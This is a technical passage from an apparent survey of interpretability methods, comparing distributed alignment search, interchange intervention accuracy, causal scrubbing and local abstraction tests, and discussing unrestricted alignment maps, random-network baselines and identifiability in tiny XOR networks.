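Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds R by training. It repeatedly picks a base and a source, carries out the swap with the current rotation, and compares the network's output with the one the algorithm predicts. It then adjusts R slightly to reduce the difference. The network's weights and the algorithm stay fixed. The researcher must choose the layer and the number of coordinates for each variable. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduces Boundless DAS, which learns that number instead. It reports that, for n coordinates and m variables, the search grows in proportion to n × m for ordinary DAS and to m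 for Boundless DAS.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* found that DAS did much better than a search over groups of whole neurons in networks trained on the two-pairs task, with random vectors as the objects. The algorithm that first checks each pair reached an IIA of up to 1.00 in the first layer with DAS, but only 0.60 with the search over neurons. Guessing would give about 0.50, because there are two possible answers. Another algorithm, which solves the task equally well but stores the identity of the first object and makes all comparisons in the last step, scored between 0.49 and 0.55 with DAS.

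The scores are somewhat optimistic because they are the best of three training runs and were measured on the same data that DAS trained on. The search can also find structure that training did not put there. In tests on networks with random weights, which performed the task at chance level, DAS did not raise IIA in small networks but did when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. The paper takes this as confirmation that DAS cannot create new behaviour, but it also means that researchers should compare a high IIA in a very wide layer with the score of a random network of the same size.

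Even when IIA is perfect, it can also be unclear what a variable represents. Another experiment used BERT, a language model from 2018, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. For example, "a man is in a taxi" implies "a man is in a car". DAS found a set of coordinates that matched the variable "the first word implies the second" with an IIA of 1.00. A second search, inside those coordinates, found a part that stored the identity of the first word with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98. The network seemed to be storing the two words rather than the relation between them. Swapping both words also swaps their relation, so the first test gives the same result in either case. In the two-pairs network, the same check scored only 0.51, which suggests that this network does store whether the objects are equal.

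A rotation is a fairly restrictive kind of function. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS more generally, with a learned function that only has to be invertible. The more flexible this function is, the less a high IIA proves, because a flexible enough function can make a wrong algorithm fit.

### Causal scrubbing

An explanation implies that some activations are interchangeable. If a unit stores only i + j, its value on 1, 3, 5 should work just as well as its value on 0, 4, 2, because i + j is 4 in both cases. *Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, tests this by replacing activations with others that should be equivalent under the explanation and checking whether the network still performs as well. Redwood applied the method to a small language model that continues repeated sequences and to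 a model that checks whether brackets balance.

For the adding network with h1 = 2(i + j), the explanation claims that h1 matters only through i + j, that h3 matters only through k, and that h2 does not matter. With 1, 3 and 5 as the base input, one round of the test might use these replacements:

| Unit | What the replacement must preserve | Input used | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | i + j = 4 | 0, 4, 2 | 8 |
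| h2 | Nothing | 6, 1, 2 | 5 |
| h3 | k = 5 | 8, 1, 5 | 5 |

The output is 8/2 + 5 = 9, the same as before. Now suppose someone claims that h1 affects the output only through whether i + j is even. The test could then replace h1 with its value on the input 4, 4, 1, which is 16, and the output would be 13. Across many such replacements, the network would often get the sum wrong, so the claim would fail.

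IIA tests whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts, while causal scrubbing tests whether the output stays the same when the algorithm predicts no change. Causal scrubbing uses the algorithm only to decide which replacements are allowed, then compares the network's outputs with and without them. The algorithm therefore does not need to produce the same kind of output as the network, which helps when researchers want to explain a continuous score with an algorithm that computes only true or false values.

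The test also splits the network into separate paths to check claims about particular connections, such as the claim that an early head matters for one later head but not another. It copies the early head once for each path from that head to the output, which turns the graph into a tree. Each copy can then run on a different input. In the example above, the copies of i, j and k that feed h1 are 0, 4 and 2, while those that feed h3 are 8, 1 and 5.

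The algorithm fills in the tree from the output backwards. For each component in the explanation, it picks an input at random from those that give the matching variable the right value, then does the same for the components that feed into it. By default, components that are unimportant under the explanation share one random input if they feed into the same important component. Redwood chose this default to keep some of the normal relationships between activations, since a network may break down if every activation comes from a different input.

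The final comparison is between averages. Performance usually means loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions are, and the score is

loss recovered = 100% × (scrubbed loss − random loss) / (original loss − random loss).

The random loss is the network's loss when its outputs are scored against the answers to the wrong inputs. If the original loss is 0.2, the random loss is 2.2 and the scrubbed loss is 0.6, the explanation recovers 80% of the difference between the random and original losses.

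Redwood preferred averages because part of a network's behaviour may be noise, such as small errors that depend on irrelevant details of the input. Replacing those details changes which inputs the errors fall on but not their average size. If every output had to stay the same, an explanation would have to account for each of these errors, even though we learn little from them about how the network does the task. But real mistakes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, as they can in the average logit difference of a circuit.

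Splitting the graph into a tree takes a lot of computation. Suppose an explanation has ten layers of three components, and each component reads all three in the layer before it. The original graph has 30 components, but the tree needs 3¹⁰ = 59,049 copies in the first layer alone. Sampling only part of the tree would save time, but it is unclear how strict the test would remain.

### Locally consistent abstraction

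Both IIA and causal scrubbing let a change travel all the way to the output. Locally consistent abstraction instead checks each computational step separately. For every variable X of the algorithm, it requires

translate(network's step for X) = algorithm's step for X(translated inputs of the step).

For the input 1, 3, 5, the adding network's first step produces h1 = 8, which translates to 4. The algorithm's first step gives 1 + 3 = 4, so the two agree. In the last step, the network computes 8/2 + 5 = 9 and the algorithm computes 4 + 5 = 9. If each step agrees for every possible value of its inputs, a whole run must agree too, because it is made up of these steps.

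Since this test compares intermediate values, it needs an explicit translation function for every variable except the output. Researchers can learn these functions from data and accept the explanation if some set of functions makes all the steps agree. The output has to stay as it is, because a function that translated every output to zero would let an algorithm pass without explaining anything.

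The researcher also has to decide whether the inputs of a step all come from a single run or each come from a different one. In the adding network with the idle unit, if all three hidden values come from one run, the one that determines the output always equals the sum of the other two, and the explanation that the network adds i + j to k passes. If the values come from different runs, they usually don't add up, and the explanation fails.

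Even when the inputs come from different runs, the test checks only the immediate result and does not pass it on to later steps, so a small error early in the network cannot grow. Apart from learning the translation functions, the computation required grows only in proportion to the size of the network and the explanation. Learning those functions is often manageable, but in the worst case it is infeasible. For example, if the network stored a value in encrypted form, a correct translation function could exist without any practical way to find it.

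## Explanations that one definition accepts and another rejects

IIA, causal scrubbing and the local test each relax full causal abstraction in a different way, so an explanation can pass one and fail another. *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev, 2023), published on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, identifies where this happens. It uses definitions and invented examples, not experiments on trained networks.

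They identify two cases where meeting one definition guarantees meeting another. An explanation that is a full causal abstraction has an IIA of 100%, because the output is one of the variables that must agree. It also passes the local test, because the immediate result of each step must agree too. For every other pair, they think each definition probably accepts some explanations that the other rejects. They thought this was fairly clear but did not write out a counterexample for every pair.

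### Invented steps and missing copies

Suppose a network always outputs 0. One of its hidden units holds i + j, but nothing later in the network uses that value. Someone claims that this unit computes i × j and that the network then ignores the result.

IIA accepts the claim because the network and the algorithm both output 0 after any swap. Causal scrubbing also accepts it because no replacement can change the output. The local test rejects it because no function can translate the unit's value into the product. The unit holds 4 for both (1, 3) and (2, 2), but their products are 3 and 4. Full causal abstraction also compares intermediate values, so it rejects the claim for the same reason.

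A constant output is an extreme case, but the same can happen with any invented step that does not affect the output. Jenner and colleagues suggest that a preference for simple explanations might exclude such steps, but they don't know whether it would completely eliminate the disagreement between definitions. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* questions whether simplicity is enough, because one extra node seems a poor reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation.

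Researchers accept this weakness because comparing internal values takes more work. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) describes dynamic causal consistency, a criterion for systems that change over time, which does compare internal values. Interventions on the explanation must correctly predict the system's next internal state, much as in the local test.

The local test does not detect duplication. Suppose two units both hold i + j, the network averages them and adds k, and an explanation mentions only the first unit. With 1, 3, 5 as the base input and 4, 5, 6 as the source, the explanation implies that swapping in the first unit's source value should give 9 + 5 = 14. The network returns (9 + 4)/2 + 5 = 11.5, because the second unit still holds 4, so IIA and full causal abstraction reject the explanation. Causal scrubbing treats the second unit as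 unimportant and may replace its value with, say, 7. This changes the base output from 9 to 10.5, so causal scrubbing also rejects the explanation.

The local test often accepts the explanation. If all the values come from one run, both units hold 4 and the last step returns 9, as the explanation predicts. The explanation usually fails if each value comes from a different run, because the two units then hold different values.

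It isn't obvious which verdict is right. The two copies always match on ordinary inputs, so someone who knows about only one can still predict every output. Jenner is confused about whether the second copy is "important for the output" if we only want to explain behaviour on actual inputs. But the second copy clearly matters to anyone who plans to edit the first and expects the output to change accordingly.

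### Values that no ordinary input produces

A swap combines activations from different runs. Each activation may be normal on its own, but the combination may never occur on a real input, so a later component that reads both can take a value it never normally has. In IIA and causal scrubbing, such values can affect the output, whereas the local test stops after one step.

An explanation can fail under IIA because it leaves out a component that looks constant. Suppose units a and b both hold i + j, a third unit computes X = a − b, and the output is a + k + 100X. X is 0 on every input, so an explanation might call it a constant and leave it out of the sum. If we run the network on i = 1, j = 3, k = 5 and replace a with 9, X becomes 5 and the output is 514. The explanation predicts 14, so it is rejected under IIA.

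The local test can accept the explanation. When a and b come from different runs, X may well be 5, but the test only translates that value, so a translation function that maps every value to 0 passes. When the test checks the output step, it takes X from a real run, where X is 0.

Jenner and colleagues say that the other tests will "sometimes" reject such explanations, because the result depends on how the network computes the constant. If X instead checked whether a single unit exceeded 18, no swap between runs on digits could trigger it, since two digits add up to at most 18.

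### How many inputs a test can mix

Causal scrubbing can produce combinations of values that the other tests cannot, because it splits the network into separate paths. Suppose component A feeds B and C, B also feeds C, and the output depends on B and C. Without splitting, replacing B and C with their values on other inputs gives an output that depends on two inputs, one for each component. Splitting creates one copy of B for the output and another for C, so the output can combine B's value on one input with a value of C computed from A on a second input and B on a third.

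According to Jenner and colleagues, this is the only respect in which causal scrubbing is stricter than all the other definitions. They expect it to reject some explanations that full causal abstraction accepts, but they give no worked example. The claim seems to depend on which values the interventions may use. If causal abstraction has to hold for every value C could take, including the mixed value, an explanation that passes should survive the splitting too. If researchers test only values that C takes on real inputs, causal scrubbing can reject an explanation that causal abstraction accepts.

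They do give a worked example for an older problem, the early versions of interchange interventions that changed one variable at a time. Five identical units each check whether a number x lies between 5 and 10, and the network outputs the majority verdict. The false explanation assigns them different jobs:

- two units check whether x is at least 5;
- two units check whether x is at most 10;
- one unit checks both conditions;
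- the output is "true" if at least four of the five say "true".

Swapping one unit never changes the network's output, because the other four form a majority. It never changes the explanation's output either, so the explanation passes. But if the base input is 1 and we replace the values of both "at least 5" units with their values on 18, the explanation predicts "true", because those two units and the two "at most 10" units are all "true". In the real network, all five units are still "false", so the network outputs "false".

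Causal scrubbing also detects the error. If the inputs are 1, 7 and 18, each equally likely, the network outputs "true" a third of the time, but after scrubbing the share falls to 11/48, or about 23%. Current versions of all the tests reject this explanation.

### Replacements that change nothing and errors that cancel

Causal scrubbing makes only the replacements that an explanation permits, so an explanation in which everything matters can pass. Suppose an explanation has one variable for each component, and each variable stores all the values it receives. For the adding network, the final variable would hold the list 1, 3, 5 instead of the sum. Each input could then be replaced only with itself, so the network would run as usual and the explanation would score 100%.

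All the other definitions reject this explanation because they compare the algorithm's results with the network's, and a list of inputs doesn't match a sum. Jenny Nitishinskaya, who worked on causal scrubbing at Redwood Research, replied in the comments that the restriction to such replacements is not fundamental and that nobody had yet got around to writing up a version without it.

The other weakness of causal scrubbing is that it compares averages. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues, 2023) describes a function that receives three digits and a fourth number, which is either 1 or −1. The function should return the sum of all four, but its answer is always 2 too high. Under the false explanation that the fourth number has no effect, causal scrubbing can replace that number at random.

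In half of the cases, the replacement equals the original and the error stays at 2. In a quarter, −1 replaces 1, which cancels the surplus and reduces the error to 0. In the remaining quarter, 1 replaces −1 and the error rises to 4. The average is still 2, so the explanation recovers 100% of the loss. This function is much more accurate than random answers, which have an average error of 6.

Comparing individual outputs reveals the mistake. The function returns 22 for the input (4, 9, 6, 1), but the explanation predicts 21, even if it includes the surplus of 2. It is off by one on every other input too, so it fails under IIA, the local test and full causal abstraction.

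Scheurer and colleagues found that cancellation mainly affects networks that do the task badly. A network that never makes mistakes cannot offset worse results on some inputs with better results on others. They recommend checking the loss on each example, which Redwood had also started to do. The comments on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* discuss judging an explanation by the worst result that its permitted replacements can produce. One co-author thought this would avoid the post's main examples of cancellation but would probably reveal less about how wrong an explanation is.

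### Small errors that grow

Tests can also disagree about how bad an imperfect explanation is. Jenner and colleagues imagine a network that simulates a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another. Its motion is chaotic, so a tiny difference in the starting position soon leads to a very different path. The network calculates with 64-bit numbers, which have about 16 significant digits. The explanation describes the same calculation with 32-bit numbers, which have about 7.

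Suppose rounding introduces an error of 0.0000001 at each step. The local test adds up the errors of the separate steps, so 1,000 steps give a total of 0.0001. But if an error grows tenfold every 100 steps, the first error reaches 1 after 700 steps, and the predicted position is useless. IIA compares the final positions, which are far apart. Causal scrubbing treats two starting positions as interchangeable if they round to the same 32-bit number, although the network maps them to different final positions.

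The local test's result is more useful to someone who wants to know what the network calculates, because the explanation has the right equations. But the explanation is as bad as the other tests indicate for predicting where the pendulum will be in a minute.

### The verdicts side by side

The verdicts in the table come from Jenner and colleagues. They discuss cancellation only in general terms, so the verdicts in the cancellation row are also based on the example from Scheurer and colleagues.

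| Explanation | Full causal abstraction | IIA | Causal scrubbing | Local test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invents steps in a network whose output is constant | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Omits one of two copies that the network averages | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Often accepts |
| Calls a component constant because it never varies on the test inputs | Sometimes rejects | Sometimes rejects | Sometimes rejects | Can accept |
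| Fails only when path-splitting mixes three inputs | May accept | May accept | May reject | Undetermined |
| Gives five identical units different jobs | Rejects | Rejects (early versions accept) | Rejects | Rejects |
| Merely stores the inputs | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| Makes errors that cancel on average | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| Simulates a 64-bit double pendulum in 32 bits | Large error | Large error | Large error | Small error |

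Many of these differences come from choices that researchers could make separately. For example, causal scrubbing could split the network into paths and still compare individual outputs. Jenner regards the existing combinations of choices as largely historical accidents.

### Whether the strictest definition is the best

Researchers could easily construct a stricter definition by accepting an explanation only if every test accepts it, or by requiring full causal abstraction on a network already split into paths. Jenner, who wrote this part of the article as a personal view, is not convinced that they should.

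A stricter test makes acceptable explanations harder to find, and it may force them to include more of the network, which makes them harder to understand. Its benefits are also unclear. One hope is that explanations that pass it will still hold on unfamiliar inputs, but Jenner notes that we don't really know how far this is true. A stricter test is easier to justify for researchers who intend to edit activations, because they need to know how their edits will change the output.

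Strictness could even be harmful in mechanistic anomaly detection, where researchers learn an explanation of how a network handles normal inputs, then treat a new input as suspicious if the explanation fails on it. Suppose a network contains a mechanism that is inactive on normal inputs but controls the output on rare ones. A very strict test might require the explanation of normal behavior to include this mechanism. The explanation would then still hold on the rare inputs, so the detector would not flag them.

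A strict test can also accept an uninformative explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that a network can serve as its own causal model unless we also require simplicity, so a complete copy of the network would pass full causal abstraction and explain nothing. The tests also don't check how a single step is computed. Scheurer and colleagues used a function that checks whether 1/x is less than 1/y, and an explanation that says it checks whether x is greater than y. The two checks are equivalent for positive numbers, and the explanation passed causal scrubbing with no loss. The other tests should also accept the explanation if it treats the comparison as one step.

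The choice of test may matter less often in practice than these examples suggest. Jenner and colleagues think it likely that the tests will often give similar results, though they did not measure this. Agreement is easy to expect in an ordinary case studied by Scheurer and colleagues, whose function added four digits from left to right. They tested 24 explanations, one for each possible order of the digits. Under causal scrubbing, the correct order and the one that swapped only the first two digits had a loss of about 0. For the other orders, the loss rose with the number of partial sums they got wrong, and random answers had a loss of 68.2. IIA and the local test should accept the same two orders, because every other order predicts a partial sum that the function never computes.

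But real explanations seldom pass any test perfectly. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of behavioural variance. The two implications apply only to perfect passes, so they are less helpful here than they seem. An explanation that is nearly a causal abstraction may still have a poor IIA, because a small internal error can change the final answer.

Nitishinskaya disputed that splitting the network into paths makes causal scrubbing stricter. She sees the splitting as a way to express more hypotheses, such as claims about a single connection between two heads.

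Both descriptions can be correct. If an explanation makes no claims about paths, splitting tests it on more combinations of inputs, which can only make it harder to pass. But splitting also lets researchers make narrower claims, some of which may pass even when the broader claim would fail.

Jenner agreed that splitting makes hypotheses more precise, but was less sure about rewriting a network more freely as a different graph that computes the same function. If any such rewriting is allowed, a hypothesis may no longer make a precise claim about the original computation. Nitishinskaya answered that the graph is mainly an aid to reasoning about causes and that there may be no single correct way to draw it. She accepted that some applications, including anomaly detection, might need to restrict which rewritings are allowed.

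## What causal abstraction accepts when the mapping is unrestricted

Like rewriting a network, causal abstraction can allow too much freedom, because researchers choose the alignment map. DAS uses a rotation, but the definition allows any reversible function. The map must be reversible so that researchers can turn the swapped values back into activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that if the map has no further limits and the network meets a few conditions, every algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it. Each of these algorithms then has an IIA of 100% under some map, so a perfect score is not evidence of how the network works.

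The theorem covers swaps whose values come from runs of the network, including runs that researchers have already altered. These are the swaps they use in practice.

### Building a map for a wrong algorithm

For example, suppose a network adds two digits, i and j. Its hidden units hold h1 = i and h2 = j, and its output is h1 + h2. Someone claims that the network first computes the product V = i × j and then outputs V + i + j − i × j. This algorithm gives the right sum for every input, but the network never multiplies anything.

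An interchange intervention should expose the mistake. If the base input is (1, 3) and V comes from the source input (4, 5), the algorithm predicts 20 + 1 + 3 − 3 = 21. To make the network's output match, we describe its hidden state by two labels instead of h1 and h2. Both labels are 13 for the input (1, 3) and 45 for the input (4, 5), so either label identifies the input. We claim that the first label stores V, which we read from a lookup table that maps 13 to 3 and 45 to 20. The second label records i and j for the last step.

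| Run | Labels | Hidden values | V | Network's output | Algorithm's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: 1, 3 | 13, 13 | 1, 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Source: 4, 5 | 45, 45 | 4, 5 | 20 | 9 | 9 |
| Base, with the first label from the source | 45, 13 | 10.5, 10.5 | 20 | 21 | 21 |

The swap produces the labels 45 and 13, a combination that no input produces. We haven't decided which hidden values this combination stands for, so we can choose 10.5 and 10.5 because they add up to 21. If we do the same for every other combination, always choosing unused hidden values, the map is reversible and the wrong algorithm has an IIA of 100%.

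Sutter and colleagues apply the same method to networks of any depth, one layer at a time. They first assign coordinates so that no two hidden states the network can reach share a value on any coordinate. They then assign each new combination of these values to an unused hidden state from which the rest of the network produces the output that the algorithm predicts. There are enough unused states because there are only countably many combinations, but uncountably many states lead to any given output.

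### The five conditions

The proof needs the following assumptions:

- One can list all the possible inputs, as is true of texts and digital images.
- No layer merges two inputs, since no translation could tell them apart afterwards.
- In every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output. Otherwise there might be no state to assign to a combination.
- The network has room for all the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one spare coordinate in each layer.
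- The network solves the task. A reversible map has no effect when nothing is swapped, so it can't correct the network's ordinary mistakes.

Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights and unlimited numerical precision almost certainly meets the second condition, meaning that it never merges two inputs. This holds even though some common components could merge inputs by turning every negative number into zero. The third condition can fail in language models whose last layer is narrow compared with their vocabulary, although Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this rarely makes a word impossible to output.

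A real computer stores numbers with limited precision, so it has finitely many unused states and the proof does not strictly apply. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training on a limited amount of data can find the map. Experiments are needed to show whether this happens in practice.

### Flexible maps in trained and random networks

Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map. For the simplest, they left the activations unchanged and searched for the best group of neurons. The second was linear, as in DAS. The third was a reversible, non-linear neural network. Each of its layers computes a number from one half of a vector and adds it to the other half, which can be undone by subtraction. More or wider layers make this map more flexible. They trained the linear and non-linear maps as in DAS and measured IIA on held-out examples.

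The first task was hierarchical equality, the two-pairs task from the earlier DAS experiments. The trained network had three layers and was over 99% accurate. With linear maps, the algorithm that first checks each pair had a much lower IIA in the third layer than in the earlier ones. A researcher might conclude that the network no longer stores the two comparisons separately by that point. But with a ten-layer reversible map, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer gave evidence about where the network stores the comparisons.

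The same algorithm reached an IIA of over 80% in a network with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%. As training went on, simpler maps gradually caught up with the flexible ones.

Every map failed for the algorithm that stores the first object's identity, and IIA stayed around 50%. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their reversible network was too small, because the object's identity still seems to be present in the activations. In their reply to the theorem, Geiger and colleagues describe the required maps as strikingly difficult to find, which fits this algorithm but not the ones that check one or both pairs.

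The second task, IOI, used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm's single variable records the order of the names. The order is ABBA in "Mary and John … John gave it to", where the answer is the first name, and ABAB in "Mary and John … Mary gave it to", where the answer is the second.

Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet with a flexible map at the middle layer, the algorithm had perfect IIA in models of every size before training, when their weights were still random. In the two smallest models, IIA was lower after training. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training these models' activations become too similar to one another for the map to extract the necessary information.

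The largest model started to solve the task at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave a nearly perfect IIA at every stage of training, including the start. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's accuracy.

The theorem does not cover the random networks, since they don't solve the task. They can still score high because IIA mostly tests what happens after a swap. When base and source differ, the swap can create a new combination, which the map can turn into activations that lead to the right answer. Without a swap, the network makes its usual mistakes, so full causal abstraction would reject the explanation. Researchers can catch such cases by reporting accuracy without swaps next to IIA, as Sutter and colleagues do. This check does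 not help with a network that solves the task by another method, like the one that adds two digits.

### Why overfitting is only part of the answer

The map in the proof works like a lookup table. It requires complete knowledge of the network and its inputs, and Sutter and colleagues call it a form of "extreme overfitting". The learned maps, however, kept their high scores on new examples, so they can't have merely memorised the right output for each training swap.

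The maps may instead have learned to do the task themselves. A random language model has no trained mechanism for IOI, but if it doesn't merge inputs, its activations still contain the words of the sentence in scrambled form. A flexible map could compute the order of the names from these activations, then set them so that the remaining layers output the right name. This would also work for new sentences. Sutter and colleagues raise a similar possibility even for linear maps, whose IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, but they leave open why the learned maps generalise.

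An example from Geiger and colleagues shows how a map can supply a step that a network lacks. Suppose a circuit for the two-pairs task computes two values. The first, d1, is "true" if the first pair matches. The second, d2, is the final answer. The circuit computes d2 directly from all four objects and copies it to the output, so changing d1 alone has no effect on the output.

Someone claims that the circuit checks whether each pair matches and then compares the results. The map uses d1 for the first pair and a new variable for the second. This new variable is "true" when d1 and d2 are equal, which happens exactly when the second pair matches. When both pairs match, d1 and d2 are both "true". If we then set the first variable to "false" and keep the second at "true", d1 becomes "false", and d2 must also become "false" to stay equal to it. The output changes to "false", as the claim predicts.

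The circuit never used d1 to produce its answer. The change reached the output because the map altered d2 too. The map works for every possible input to the circuit and does not depend on memorising examples.

The maps for IOI generalised to new sentences with familiar names, but not to new names. When Sutter and colleagues trained the maps on one set of names and tested them on another, IIA was low. Whether this counts as overfitting depends on how broadly we expect an explanation to generalise.

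### Restricting maps to linear ones

The most direct response is to allow only linear maps. The trick with the two digits then fails, because fixing a linear map on the hidden states that ordinary inputs produce also fixes it on every state that a swap can create from them. Geiger and colleagues also mention a practical reason for using linear maps, which is that later parts of a network can easily read linearly encoded information.

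Researchers who use only linear maps may miss a variable that the network stores in another way. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks (which process a sequence one step at a time) trained to repeat a series of symbols. These networks store a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's length, and a linear map cannot separate the two. It is unclear how much this matters for language models. Geiger and colleagues know of no causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, but a search limited to linear maps would be unlikely to find one.

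Allowing only linear maps also makes some arguments circular, because a study that assumes a network's representations are linear cannot then show that they are. Linear maps can still give misleading results, since DAS could raise IIA even in random networks when the hidden layer was very wide.

### Trading accuracy against complexity

Researchers could instead allow any map but penalize complex ones. In the largest Pythia model, the algorithm for IOI needed a map with several layers before training and only one or two layers later. The best IIA was about the same throughout, but the simpler map suggests that training had made the order of the names easier to use.

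There is no agreed way to weigh IIA against the complexity of the map. If a linear map gives an IIA of 90% and a two-layer map gives 100%, it isn't clear which result should count as the network's score. The answer may also depend on how complexity is measured, because the number of layers in a reversible network is only one possible measure.

Researchers who use probes have had the same problem, since a powerful enough probe can learn a task by itself. They have proposed subtracting what a probe can memorise, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, and preferring the probe that gives the shortest description of the data. According to Sutter and colleagues, none of this settled the debate. They advise deciding case by case. Linear maps are reasonable for researchers who have grounds to expect a linear representation, while others have to investigate the trade-off. Sutter and colleagues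 are inclined to read their own IOI results as support for linear representations but admit they can't justify this formally.

### Asking what the explanation is for

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem's conclusion in the sense that they are willing to say a network implements every algorithm for which a reversible map exists. Such a map gives real control, because anyone who has it can make the network respond as the algorithm predicts. They connect the conclusion to an older argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, under a loose definition of computation, nearly any physical object carries out nearly any program.

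They deny that every implementation is a good explanation. We usually want to know what a network will do on untested inputs or after further training. Suppose a child can do the two-pairs task with shapes and faces. If the child has a general internal state for "these two are the same", we should expect the child to succeed with arrows too. An explanation that mentions this state is useful because it predicts that success. The map therefore has to pick out a state that the child, or the network, will also use for new objects.

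Geiger and colleagues cite some evidence that variables found with linear maps can help predict how a language model will handle altered versions of a task, such as the same question about a price in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. By the same standard, the flexible maps' failure on new names would count against them.

This approach doesn't rule out non-linear maps in advance, but it also doesn't produce a single verdict on an explanation. Researchers have to decide which new inputs matter, and an explanation may be good enough for one purpose but not another. A failure on new inputs can also be hard to interpret, because the network may handle them by a different method. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restrictions on maps to vary between tasks and kinds of system, and they don't offer a general rule for finding them.

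### Random networks as a baseline

Whichever maps researchers allow, they can run the same method on an untrained network. The result is a null baseline, the score to expect when there is no trained mechanism to find.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that findings about networks should have to pass a statistical test against such a baseline. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses found regions of its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance. The paper lists similar results for probes, sparse autoencoders, circuits and causal abstraction when applied to random neural networks.

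To run their test, researchers randomise the network's weights many times, apply the same method to each random network, and compute

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (1 + number of random networks).

A small p means that random networks rarely do as well as the trained one. With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. If all 20 match the trained network, p is 1. A perfect IIA for IOI with an eight-layer map would probably have a p near 1, since random Pythia models reach nearly the same score. Linear maps should give a lower p, because they approached a perfect score only on trained models.

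Méloux and colleagues tried the test on probes but not on causal abstraction. Their probes used BERT's activations to predict whether a film review was positive, and did much better than guessing in every layer. But the test could not distinguish them in any layer from probes on 20 random versions of BERT. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, did better than those on the random networks only in the middle layers.

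The result also depends on what researchers randomise. In a third experiment, on predicting the coordinates of places from their names, Méloux and colleagues kept the model's original word vectors and randomised only the later layers. The word vectors already contained some geographical information, so this baseline did better than guessing, but the trained model still clearly beat it in the final layers. Comparing the two measures what the later layers add, whereas a fully randomised baseline would also count the information in the word vectors.

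Méloux and colleagues consider this test "a very low bar". Beating random networks shows that training affected the score, but several incompatible algorithms might all pass. They attribute most of the field's false findings to a lack of identifiability, meaning that more than one explanation can pass the same test. They want researchers to state in advance which interventions count, which explanations are admissible and how to measure errors, so that they can then ask whether one explanation is best.

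## Counting the explanations that pass in very small networks

The most direct way to find out whether only one explanation passes a test is to try every explanation. A language model has far too many components for this. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, an earlier study by Méloux and three colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, did it for networks with a few units.

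The study borrows the idea of identifiability from statistics. Suppose we can observe only the sum of two numbers, and the sum is 10. The numbers could be 4 and 6, or 3 and 7, and measuring the sum more precisely wouldn't tell us which. Similarly, if several explanations pass a test perfectly, repeating the test won't show which one is right.

The researchers compared two explanations only if both were of the same behaviour and came from the same search strategy. They called the two incompatible if the algorithms differed, or if the algorithm was the same but located in different parts of the network.

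### Every explanation of one XOR network

XOR, or "exclusive or", is true when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is true. The study's main example is a network that computes XOR perfectly with two hidden layers of three units each. It has 2 × 3 + 3 × 3 + 3 × 1 = 18 connections, so there are at most 2¹⁸ = 262,144 ways to keep some of them and drop the rest, few enough for a computer to try them all.

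The researchers used two search strategies. In the first, which they call "where-then-what", they looked for circuits that give the same answers as the whole network when run on their own. They then interpreted each circuit by assigning a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to each of its units, with a rule for which activations count as 0 and which as 1. An interpretation passed if the gates' outputs matched the 0s and 1s given by this rule at every step.

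The second strategy, "what-then-where", started with two candidate algorithms for XOR. The researchers searched all groups of units for ones that could hold the algorithms' intermediate variables, and required an IIA of 100%.

| Candidates | Pass condition | Number that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits | Same answers as the whole network | 85 |
| Interpretations of those circuits | Gates agree with the activations at every step | 25, or 535.8 per circuit on average |
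| Mappings of two algorithms onto groups of units | IIA of 100% | 159 |

The study's overview diagram shows 25 interpretations, but its text reports an average of 535.8 per circuit, or about 45,500 across all 85 circuits. The smaller number may refer to a single circuit or leave out near-duplicates. On either count, more than one interpretation fits the activations.

Finding 85 circuits is less surprising given that XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so a circuit needs just four right answers. Some of the 85 may also be another circuit plus a harmless extra connection. Extra connections can't explain the whole count, though, because many incompatible circuits remained even when the researchers required them to be minimal.

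The 159 mappings are harder to dismiss because they only assign variables to groups of units, whereas the theorem on unrestricted maps relies on elaborate translations. Both algorithms had several perfect mappings. However, the study defines IIA separately for each variable. Swapping several variables at once can reveal errors that single swaps miss, so it might reject some of the 159.

### Two explanations of XOR side by side

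We can describe XOR either as "A without B, or B without A" or as "at least one of A and B, but not both". The two descriptions always give the same answer, but their intermediate steps differ. The following invented network carries out both sets of steps and would fit inside the network in the study.

In the network's first layer, h1 is on when only A is true, h2 when only B is true, and h3 when both are true. In the second layer, g1 is on when any unit in the first layer is on, and g2 is on when h3 is on but h1 and h2 are off. The output is on when g1 is on and g2 is off.

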